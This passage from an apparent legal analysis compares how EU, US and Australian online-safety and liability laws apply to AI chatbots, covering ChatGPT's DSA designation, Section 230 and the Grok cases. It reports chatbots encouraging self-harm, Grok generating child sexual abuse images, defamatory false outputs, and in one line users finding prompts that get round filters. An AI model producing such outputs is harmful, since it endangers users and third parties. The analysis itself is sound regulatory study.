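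OpenAI could argue that custom GPTs are a minor feature of a service people mostly use for other things, and that nobody can use one without ChatGPT. Recital 13 excludes minor features of roughly this kind. The strength of that argument depends on how much people use custom GPTs, and Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that the number of users is unknown. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can show that custom GPTs alone reach 45 million people a month.

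Some commentators were glad that the Commission avoided the platform category. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that this category would have shielded OpenAI from liability by implying that the model's output is user material that OpenAI merely hosts. Lorente and Gardhouse's argument for the category does not carry this implication, because they concede that the output is not hosted content and rely only on what users write or upload.

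### The objection that ChatGPT writes its own answers

In *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University sets out the case against classifying ChatGPT as a search engine, though he does not reject the classification outright. The Act covers only intermediary services. Intermediaries have no editorial responsibility for the content they handle because they are supposed to stay essentially neutral towards it. Search engines fit this model because they generally find pages that other people produced. A language model composes new text, which is closer to what an editor or publisher does.

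Someone who holds this view could add that the phrase "in any format" doesn't bring ChatGPT within the definition, because it describes the form of results rather than who may write them, and it applies only to a service that is already an intermediary.

In 2023, Hacker and colleagues made a similar argument about hosting, which Lorente and Gardhouse quote and answer. Hacker and colleagues argued that users of a language model request information but "can hardly be said to provide" it, because the model produces the text. They relied on a 2011 Court of Justice ruling that a host can lose its protected status if it gives up its neutral position, for example by promoting its users' content. A company whose model writes the content intervenes much more than that.

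The Uber ruling might give OpenAI another argument. The court treated Uber's app as part of a larger transport service, and OpenAI could likewise present web search as part of a writing and reasoning tool that is not an intermediary. The comparison is imperfect because Uber's passengers had no use for the app without a ride, whereas many people use ChatGPT's search for its own sake. Lorente and Gardhouse also cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, so search is a substantial part of the service.

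The argument from neutrality is the weakest part of the case against classifying ChatGPT as a search engine. The 2011 eBay ruling concerned the company's exemption from liability, not whether it had to assess risks. The European Parliament and Council stated in recital 41 that the Act's duties "are independent from the question of liability", so a search engine could lose its exemption and still have all of those duties. Google and Bing now put model-written summaries in their results. If writing a summary took a service outside the Act, Google could escape its duties by replacing its links with summaries.

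The claim about authorship is stronger, but it does not apply equally to everything ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT summarizes web pages, it passes on other people's information in new words, and Bassini accepts that a search result can be a summary. When it answers without consulting any sources, there is no identifiable third party whose information it could be passing on. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam whom The Next Web cites, describes ChatGPT as partly a search engine, partly a platform and partly something like a publisher of its own content, but the Act has no category for that last role.

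### The decision of August 2026

The Commission's position changed over three years. In 2023, an official said that future AI legislation was more likely to cover systems such as ChatGPT, and that the Digital Services Act would apply where they were linked with services like Google, Bing or YouTube (Agence Europe, *DSA European Commission adopts its first set of designations*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that from 2024 the Commission and OpenAI both treated ChatGPT as having the general duties of a search engine.

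In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the previous six months, well over twice the threshold for a very large search engine. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said only that language models could fall under the Act and that this needed "case-by-case" analysis, GDN Online reported.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, its first designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Its published reasoning, two sentences in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that ChatGPT is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The Commission uses "hybrid" to mean that ChatGPT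 both generates answers and searches the web. Lorente and Gardhouse use the word to mean a combination of search engine and platform, a view the Commission did not adopt. The Commission's announcement did not explain how a service that writes its own answers can be an intermediary.

By then the declared figure was an average of 159.1 million monthly users for the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. That put ChatGPT above Bing's 119 million and well below Google Search's 364 million. The companies report these numbers themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method. The latest count in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, up 54% in a year.

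OpenAI must comply with the additional duties within four months of notification, a deadline the European Commission gives as "by January 2027". It must assess and reduce the systemic risks its service creates, including risks from illegal content and risks to minors, fundamental rights, elections, public security and people's physical and mental well-being. It must also undergo independent audits every year, give outside researchers access to data and publish an archive of its advertisements, which ChatGPT began showing in Europe in August. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue. The Commission supervises OpenAI with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because the company's EU establishment is in Ireland.

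Some of these duties are hard to apply to a chatbot. A very large service that uses recommender systems must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling, such as a chronological feed on a social network. Bassini observes that it is unclear what counts as a recommender system in a chatbot. A broad definition could affect any assistant that tailors its replies to what it remembers about the user.

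### Answers written without a search

The Commission designated "ChatGPT", but the user figures it relied on count only people who use what OpenAI calls "our online search features". If the designation covers only those features, most conversations could fall outside it. Politico reported that the duties should apply when somebody asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but might not when they discuss whom to vote for. According to The Next Web, experts told Politico that they could not be sure what OpenAI had to do without the full text of the decision.

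The boldest argument for covering these conversations, that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it does not search, stretches Article 3(j) too far. Lorente and Gardhouse compare the patterns its model learned from much of the internet to an index. They cite research in which a model's retrieval of many facts resembled a simple lookup, and argue that language models and search engines meet the same need for information. But Article 3(j) refers to searches of websites, and a model that answers only from its stored patterns does not search any. Article 3(q), which defines a search engine's users, also refers to information "indexed and presented" to them, while Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that the information in a model can no longer be traced to particular sources. On their reading, almost any general chatbot would be a search engine, with or without internet access.

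A more modest argument is that the Act applies to services, and ChatGPT is one service. It runs searches automatically when needed, and the user types into the same box either way. The Commission's earlier practice points the other way. It designated Snapchat for its social networking and not its messaging, and in January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for public broadcasts. However, private messaging does not reach the public and so falls outside the definition of an online platform, which gave the Commission a reason in the Act to exclude it. Messaging is also easier to separate from the rest of an app than answers that use search are from other answers in the same conversation.

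Companies have so far counted users narrowly. OpenAI counts search users, and DuckDuckGo bases its estimate for its chatbot service, Duck.ai, on queries "with web search". This approach affects which companies have the duties, but it doesn't settle which answers the duties cover, because the rule for counting users is separate. A chatbot with 60 million EU users could stay below the threshold if only half of them triggered a search.

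Article 34 may be a better basis for covering the conversations. It requires a designated company to assess risks that stem from its service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's chat function is arguably one of these. The Commission's announcement mentions powers to investigate "any related system" where applicable. The chat function would only have to be related to the search service, which seems fairly easy to show because the same interface delivers both, and an unsearched answer would not have to count as a search result. OpenAI could reply that a related system matters only for the risks it adds to search, and that emotional dependence on a chatbot has little to do with search.

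Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, fears this narrower view will prevail. She called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine" and warned that emotional dependency and manipulative design fall outside the Act's strongest obligations. Bassini expects more from the designation and thinks the Commission can now require OpenAI to build in protections for users' well-being, possibly including emergency mechanisms for people at immediate risk. The designation may also affect answers outside its legal scope. The same model can answer with or without searching the web, so if OpenAI retrains it to handle health questions more carefully when it searches, its answers without search will probably change too.

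### Grok inside X

The Commission could investigate Grok without classifying it, because X was already a designated platform. On 26 January 2026, it opened a case about whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's functions on the platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). One issue is whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

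On this route, the Commission can ask how Grok changed the risks on X because Grok was a feature of X, regardless of whether it searched the web or who counts as the author of its images. Before the ChatGPT decision, an unnamed Commission source said that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network "as Grok is", according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The result is a little perverse, since a chatbot built into a large platform can face scrutiny for everything it does there, while a more popular standalone one may face it only for search.

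X's designation does not obviously extend to the standalone version of Grok. For the Act's heaviest duties to apply, that version would itself have to qualify as a search engine or platform and attract 45 million monthly EU users. Investigations are also slow, usually taking 18 to 24 months according to Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that Grok generated and users spread on X, and argues that the Act's rules on systemic risk should have helped to prevent this. She doubts that regulators will be able to enforce the Act against more contested content if they cannot do so in such a clear case. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect at the start of December 2026, in the week she wrote.

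### Requests (a) and (b)

The imaginary assistant can search the web, so it is probably an online search engine under the Act, whatever its size. With fewer than 45 million monthly EU users, it would have only the general duties. It would have to provide clear terms and a point of contact, for example, but would not have to assess systemic risks. Both requests are therefore more interesting if the assistant is large enough for the Commission to have designated it.

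In request (a), the assistant encouraged self-harm without searching, so its reply was not a search result, and nobody made it available to the public. The most plausible way to apply the Act is through Article 34. If the chat function is a related system, the company must assess the risk that its assistant harms users' mental and physical well-being, and take steps to reduce it. Unlike the British duties on illegal content, this duty applies even if nobody has committed a crime. It concerns the pattern across many conversations, so the Commission could penalise a company that had ignored the risk, but would find it much harder to treat one reply as a breach.

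Request (b), the health question, is a straightforward case. The assistant searched the web, and both the pages it found and the answer it wrote are results "in any format". Recital 119 of the AI Act describes an output that combines search results with information from the model's training, so there is less need than in the UK to separate the two. The Digital Services Act doesn't require the answer to be correct, but Article 34 lists public health among the systemic risks, so a designated company would have to consider whether its assistant regularly gives wrong dosages.

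If the assistant answered the same question from memory the next day and made the same mistake, whether the company had to act would depend on the unsettled argument about related systems.

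## Whose content is a generated answer? Section 230 in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Online Safety Act or the Digital Services Act. Authorship matters most under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 to protect online services from lawsuits over what their users post. Companies therefore generally want Section 230 to cover them, whereas they usually prefer to fall outside the British and European laws.

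*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider", which it defines as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. In a case about Instagram, a Massachusetts court split this defence into three conditions, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, and the information must come from someone else. The third condition is the difficult one for chatbots because the words "in part" allow two parties to be responsible for the same sentence. A company whose model helped to create the sentence therefore cannot meet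 that condition just by showing that the user contributed.

### Material contribution

Courts ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, because almost no website would be immune if any help at all made a company partly responsible. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, decided in 2008 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Roommates.com required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter matches. The court denied immunity for the questions and the filtering, because the site had built the alleged discrimination into them. It granted immunity for discriminatory remarks that some subscribers wrote in an open comments box, because the site had not asked for them.

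One of the court's examples applies well to language models. An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps immunity, but one who deletes the "not" from a message saying that somebody "did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the deletion turns an innocent sentence into a libel.

Suppose the imaginary assistant answers request (b), the health question, by quoting a web page word for word. If the advice is dangerous, the page's author made it so, and the assistant's maker has about as good a claim to immunity as a search engine that displays an extract.

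A summary of several pages is harder to classify. Section 230 protects providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a digest is close to a summary. If every page recommends the same dangerous dose and the assistant repeats it, the danger came from the pages, but if the pages warn against that dose and the summary drops the word "not", the model has made the same kind of edit as in the court's example. A judge would have to compare the answer with its sources, which is seldom possible at the start of a case.

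Combining sources may also make a company responsible for the result. Goldman (2026) reports in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that a court treated the data company LiveRamp as a content provider for dossiers on individuals that it sold. In Germany, which has no Section 230, a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in one of its AI-written search summaries, which the court called "a self-contained statement" (Connor, Deutsche Welle). Google said it would appeal.

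The claim to immunity is weakest for request (a), where the model encourages self-harm without consulting any page. The only other person involved is the user, who described wanting to hurt themselves but did not write the encouragement.

### Arguments for and against immunity

Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it offers no defence when ChatGPT creates the content, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. At a Supreme Court hearing the same year, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that software that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content. Neither remark binds a court. Krista Baughman, a lawyer who sues AI companies for defamation, argues in the Daily Journal that the text of Section 230 addresses information from third parties, while a chatbot's output is new. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh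 and Jane Bambauer also conclude in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

There is also a practical argument against immunity for a model's maker. When a website is immune for a libellous post, the victim can at least in theory sue the person who wrote it, but if a model generates the libel and its maker is immune, the victim may have nobody to sue.

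On the other side, Brown, a journalist at the magazine Reason, favours keeping generative AI within Section 230, and the law firm Crowell & Moring explains how it might be protected. Supporters can point out that a model writes nothing until a user prompts it, and that it learned what to write from other people's text. They can also warn that companies facing a lawsuit over every error would stop their chatbots from discussing real people or contested subjects.

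The argument from prompts is persuasive when the user dictates the substance, for example by asking for a more polished version of an accusation they have already written. It is weak when a chatbot invents a crime in reply to a neutral question. The argument from training data seems weaker still. Human writers also learn from other people's work, but nobody would say that those people "provided" an accusation the writer made up.

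### What courts have decided

No American court appears to have made a final ruling on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answer. Defendants in the best-known cases have mostly relied on other defences.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. The National Law Review reports that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims focused on specific design features. It also reports that the company argued its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, but the court was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. Character.AI did not invoke Section 230. A source who spoke to Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that companies doubt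 the defence would work, though a defendant can also omit an argument for tactical reasons.

Google also did not raise Section 230 when the activist Robby Starbuck sued over statements by its AI tools, including false accusations of sexual assault. According to the Delaware ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Google contested damages, publication and malice, and assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory. Judge Meghan Adams let the case continue under Delaware's lenient standard for surviving early dismissal. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in an earlier defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, but the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that it did so on fault and damages.

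The closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Investors alleged that swindlers had used Meta's tools to advertise a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock. One of these tools generates new text and images from an advertiser's message. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced its wording without the swindlers' input, but wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta". At that stage he had to assume the investors' allegations were true, so he did not find that Meta had in fact written the advertisements.

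On the same day, the judge dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent advertisements. Section 230 protects the spreading of other people's content. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 protects material a model copies verbatim but not new model output. Most of a chatbot's answers would then be unprotected, though another judge could distinguish a tool that embellishes advertisements from an assistant that summarises web pages.

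The lawsuits over Grok may provide a more direct test. Three Tennessee teenagers allege that Grok turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors*). In a separate proposed class action, the parties were still arguing in summer 2026 over whether to move the case from California to Texas (KQED, *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*).

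An appeals court may not answer the question soon. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) explains that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it immunity. An AI company in the Ninth Circuit that loses an early ruling on Section 230 may therefore have to fight the rest of the case before it can appeal, and many companies would rather settle.

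Congress could act sooner. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from Section 230's protection, but the bill lapsed. In 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would instead treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones. An explicit exclusion would create a problem like the one with synthetic nicotine. Companies could argue that Congress had no need to exclude AI unless Section 230 already covered it, and claim immunity for everything their models generated before the change.

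### The mirror effect

The investors in *Bouck* had overcome Meta's immunity by alleging that it helped to create the advertisements. In June 2026 Meta argued that, if that was true, the case was about its own false statements concerning securities, and a 1998 federal statute barred the investors from suing over those under state law. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case.

If a chatbot's reply is the company's own content, the company loses its Section 230 immunity in the United States, but the reply also falls outside British duties that apply only to user-generated content. In the EU, the same classification strengthens the argument that ChatGPT is not an intermediary. A company therefore has an incentive to attribute an answer to the user in an American court but to itself when dealing with Ofcom.

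The Take It Down Act of 2025 has this effect in the United States too. It requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) told the Senate how it was preparing to enforce it. The Act mainly covers services that provide a forum for user-generated content. X must remove such an image on request if a user posts it there, but a standalone image generator that shows its pictures only to the person who asked for them may have no equivalent duty. Its maker could still face a lawsuit and would have a weak claim to Section 230 immunity.

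The two statutes treat shared authorship differently. Under Section 230, content counts as the company's if the company is even partly responsible for it. The British Act treats content that could be both the user's and the provider's as the user's. If someone asks Grok for an image in a public thread on X, the image could be xAI's content in California and the user's in London. X would then have British duties about an image for which xAI had no American immunity.

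Losing immunity also does not create a duty. Someone who sues over a chatbot's answer still has to show that the company broke some other law, and usually has to wait until the harm has happened. The British and European duties require companies to assess risks in advance.

### Unfair or deceptive practices

Regulators can avoid the question of authorship by bringing a claim that does not depend on it. The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices in most industries, whatever the product. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. In request (a), the Federal Trade Commission could ask whether the company had advertised the assistant as safe when it knew otherwise, or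 had released it without obvious safeguards. The agency would not have to decide who wrote the encouragement to self-harm.

Section 230 contains no general exception for consumer protection law, so this approach works only if the claim really concerns the company's own conduct. State attorneys general, who enforce similar state laws, have been careful to frame their claims this way. When Minnesota sued TikTok, the judge rejected the company's Section 230 defence because the state was challenging how the app's features "are designed to facilitate known harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026).

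Kentucky took this approach to chatbots in January 2026. In its complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General's Office (2026) accused Character Technologies of unfair and deceptive practices and of marketing a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own laws. It also notes that 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", and that California opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026.

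The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began with a study in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to provide information. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Its questions covered how the companies enforce age limits and what they do with personal information from users' conversations, according to the FTC's announcement. The report was still forthcoming in June 2026, when the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that it would inform enforcement but signalled a cautious approach at first. The FTC does not appear to have published findings from the study since.

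A broader FTC investigation followed. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported on 30 September that the agency was examining several AI developers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which draws on CBS and ABC, says the investigation began in the summer and concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts. Neither CBS nor ABC described the specific conduct under investigation.

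Such general laws give regulators wide discretion, so enforcement can change with the administration. In 2024 the agency acted against Rytr, an AI writing service, alleging that it gave customers the means to "pollute" the market with fake reviews. The Trump administration later told the agency to review past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", as Mondaq recounts, and the agency set aside the Rytr order in December 2025. Deception claims depend on what a company tells its customers. The maker of the imaginary assistant promises only help with everyday questions, so a regulator might have to claim unfairness instead and prove that the injury was substantial and that users could not reasonably have avoided it.

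## Australia's catch-all category for internet services

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can usually establish that the law covers a chatbot without deciding who wrote its answers. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act 2021 more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Act has no category for AI. Standalone chatbots instead belong to a residual category, which covers services that the more specific categories leave out. This avoids the British gap for one-to-one chats, but a company learns very little about its duties from being in the category.

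### Designated internet services

The Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) defines two specific classes of service and a residual one. A "social media service" must exist mainly to let two or more users interact socially, and must let them post material. A "relevant electronic service" is one for email, messaging, online games or chat. A standalone chatbot is neither, because even a "chat service" has to let its users communicate with other users, and a chatbot's user talks only to software.

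Section 14 defines a "designated internet service" as any service that lets people access material, or delivers material to them, over an internet connection. The definition excludes the two classes above, on-demand television, services that a minister has excluded, and services whose material nobody in Australia can access. "Material" means text, data, sound, images or anything else. A chatbot that sends text to even one person in Australia therefore qualifies, whether or not it searches the web or has a share button.

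The Act also treats material as "provided on" a service once a single user can access it. Suppose a man asks a standalone chatbot to undress a colleague in a photograph and shows nobody the result. Ofcom could not investigate that kind of case, but in Australia an explicit enough image would appear to meet the Act's definition of a non-consensual intimate image, which includes altered pictures. But a removal order would achieve little if the man had already saved a copy.

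The same definition covers the website of every bakery, parish and primary school in Australia, and most of those abroad. The Act leaves it to codes and standards to distinguish image generators from these sites. The industry drafts the codes and the Commissioner registers them, while the Commissioner writes the standards.

### The 2024 standard

The eSafety Commissioner made the *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* in June 2024. Parliament did not disallow it before the deadline that November, and it came into force on 22 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*. The standard covers material involving child sexual exploitation, support for terrorism, serious crime and violence, and illegal drug use. It applies to written descriptions as well as pictures,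 so a text-only chatbot can breach it.

A "high impact generative AI" service is one that uses machine learning to let users produce material and is "capable of being used to generate synthetic high impact material". For these services, high impact material means roughly hardcore pornography and anything that Australia's classification system would ban outright. The maker's intentions are irrelevant, but a service falls outside the class if its controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial", a word the standard does not define.

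That exit rewards companies for building good filters, presumably by design, but it also removes this class's duty to keep testing filters that work. If users then discover a prompt that gets round the filters, the service may re-enter the class without the company having changed anything. The company is the first to judge whether its service belongs in the class, and the Commissioner may see the problem only after something has gone wrong.

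Services in the class have demanding duties. They must:

- prevent their AI features from generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, and regularly test and adjust their models to reduce the risk;
- automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs;
- make the model's outputs distinguishable, for example by embedding a marker of where they came from;
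- warn users who look for child sexual abuse images that this is a crime, and direct people to places where they can report such material or get help.

A service that averaged at least one million monthly users in Australia over the previous calendar year must also invest in better ways of detecting and deterring abuse. The standard allows for companies that build on models they cannot fully see or control, but requires them to rely on whatever other safeguards are available.

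A "model distribution platform" makes machine learning models available and lets users upload their own. There is no minimum number of users. Its terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to stop their models from generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The platform must also deter this use, act when it learns of it, accept complaints about what its models generate, and report some material to the police or specialist organisations. It does not have the specific duties to test models or scan prompts. Illegal images that somebody makes at home with a downloaded model are not part of the platform's service, but the platform must let people complain about them.

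Under a note in the standard, a distribution platform stays out of the generative AI class even if users can run the models on the site. The operator of an image generator could try to exploit this by letting users upload models and claiming the lighter duties of a distribution platform. The Commissioner could reply that a service belongs to the class that best matches its predominant purpose, which is how the standard resolves most overlaps, but that argument might not succeed against such an explicit note.

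A third class, "enterprise" services, affects the companies behind many chatbots because it includes supplying a trained model for other businesses to build into their products. The standard treats these services as low risk. The supplier must give the Commissioner certain documents on request and report some changes to the service's features, but has few other duties. A developer can therefore have almost no duties for a model it licenses to an airline, even if the same model brings heavy duties in the developer's own app.

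Providers of most other services must assess their services' risk and place them in one of three tiers, though the bakery does not have to. A site that mainly gives information for business, health, news or similar purposes starts in the lowest tier if it restricts what users can post and limits any chat function to purposes such as information or customer support. The airline's help bot should qualify. It would be harder to argue that a general-purpose assistant that also writes stories and draws pictures mainly provides information.

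### Codes for companion chatbots

The 2024 standard does little about a chatbot that has sexual conversations with a 13-year-old if it doesn't produce material that the classification system would ban. Nine later codes cover material lawful for adults but unsuitable for children. According to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*, the first three, for search engines, hosting companies and internet providers, took effect on 27 December 2025. The other six, including one for designated internet services, took effect on 9 March 2026.

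These codes explicitly cover generative AI systems and companion chatbots, which are among the services that must take meaningful steps to keep children away from age-inappropriate content, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) notes that some of the measures apply only to pornography, self-harm material, high-impact violence and simulated gambling. One of the main obligations is to check users' ages, according to HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025).

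Drafting these codes exposed a weakness in the residual category. A designated internet service cannot be a social media or messaging service, so rules written for this category stop applying when a company puts its chatbot inside a social network. eSafety objected in 2025 that the industry's draft measures for companion chatbots did not extend to social media or messaging services. Under those drafts, a chatbot could have faced fewer rules because it was part of a social network, the reverse of Grok's position in the EU. The final social media code covers companion chatbot features, according to HSF Kramer's summary.

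### The cost of covering everything

The main argument for the Australian design is speed. The Commissioner wrote rules for image generators and model-sharing sites within two years of ChatGPT's release, and nobody had to amend the Act or argue that a chatbot was a search engine. Companies also gain less than in Britain from redesigning a product to avoid regulation, because a chatbot without web search or group chats is still a designated internet service.

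But the classification problem has moved to the codes and standards. A company has to work out which one applies and then which class it belongs to under that instrument, and the classes differ between instruments. eSafety's *Codes and Standards* (2025), the regulator's guidance, has an appendix that separately explains how the standard and the age-restricted code sort designated internet services. The industry and an appointed official also made choices that Parliament might have made, such as what an image generator must scan and which companies get an exemption. Parliament could veto the standard, which is a real but blunt check.

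Some critics object to the sorting itself. Rys Farthing told a parliamentary committee that Australia concentrated on "which piece of content is what and which user is what" instead of on how platforms create risk, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*. Farthing thought the country could do both. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* records that an independent review of the Act suggested scaling companies' obligations to their reach and risk. The government chose a general duty of care.

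### The duty of care draft

In September 2026, the government released an exposure draft of the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). It keeps the Act's broad classes, including designated internet services, and makes each an "online service" with a duty to ensure a safe online environment so far as is reasonably practicable. It repeals the provisions for industry codes and standards, which also removes the narrower classes for generative AI and model distribution. Each company must instead assess its own risks at least once a year and before making changes that could create new risks.

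The draft also adds a class for services that let users generate material with AI and share it through another listed service. The addition is puzzling because a standalone chatbot is already a designated internet service, so the new class seems unnecessary for most products. It might matter for software that runs on the user's own computer and so does not deliver its output over the internet. Companies could also argue from the wording that Parliament meant to cover generative AI only where users can share the results, leaving a gap similar to Britain's. That argument looks weak, because the draft lists the classes as alternatives and a service needs to fit only one.

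Other clauses suit chatbots better. Harm can come from "material or conduct", whether or not a user engaged in the conduct, so it doesn't matter that a machine has no criminal intent. The draft exempts lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults", but a conversation with a chatbot involves only one adult. The Commissioner could use false identities to test services, including by prompting an AI system to see what it generates.

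A new, much narrower power lets the Commissioner order app stores and search engines to remove an app or website, or links to it, if its main purpose or main use is generating fake nude images. This covers a dedicated "nudify" app but not a general-purpose assistant such as Grok, because even an enormous number of such images could be a small share of its total use.

The opposition mainly objected to who would make the remaining decisions. The draft lets a minister exempt low-risk services, add to the list of harmful material and decide which services count as social media for part of the duty. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* argued that this gave the Communications Minister too much power and that the safeguards for free speech were inadequate. The minister would have to seek the Commissioner's advice before granting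 exemptions or adding to the list, but would not have to follow it.

### From draft to Act

The lower house passed the bill on 28 October 2026 after amending it to add a harm specific to chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting, says the amendment covers chatbot material or conduct that both simulates emotional intimacy and fosters a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships. Children may still use chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment describes a behaviour, so it could apply to a general-purpose assistant that a teenager treats as a friend, even if its maker never marketed it as a companion.

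The Senate passed the bill in November with the support of the Greens, who obtained a right for users to sue companies directly. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports penalties of A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, and says the law supersedes the industry codes. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* says the law covers AI chatbot providers. Because users can sue, judges may define a "safe online environment" for chatbots before the Commissioner does.

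Senator Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, called the legislation vague and said it rested on "undefined concepts of harm". iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* reported that eSafety rejected a warning that the bill would chill free speech and pointed out that internet companies depend on engagement to make money. That dependence is a reason to regulate the companies, but it doesn't establish how cautious a chatbot has to be. The draft did list the harms it covered. The term "reasonably practicable" is vaguer, because a company must weigh the likelihood and severity of each harm against cost and privacy.

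The power over nudify apps was in effect by early December, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. Under the draft, the duty of care would begin a year after the bill became law, and the codes and standards would end at the same time. If the final Act kept that timetable, the codes and standards will apply to chatbots until late 2027.

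### Requests (a), (b) and (c)

The imaginary assistant is a designated internet service in all three cases. In request (a), where it encourages self-harm, that classification gives an adult user little protection under the older rules. The 2024 standard covers other material, and the age-restricted codes mainly protect children. The Act's provisions on the abuse of adults require that somebody probably intended serious harm, which is also the difficulty with British criminal law. The duty of care would change the result, because the draft lists encouragement of self-harm among the harms from which companies must protect everyone, and does not require a second user, a web search or a crime.

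A wrong dosage in request (b) is not on the draft's list of serious harms to adults. It might count if the user is a child, because the draft's list for children includes any material that could seriously harm a child.

Australia differs most from Britain on the image in request (c). In Britain, the duties fall on the social network once the user posts the image. In Australia, if the assistant belongs to the high impact class, its maker must prevent it from generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror images, even if the user never posts them.

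## When a chatbot's answer counts as regulated financial advice

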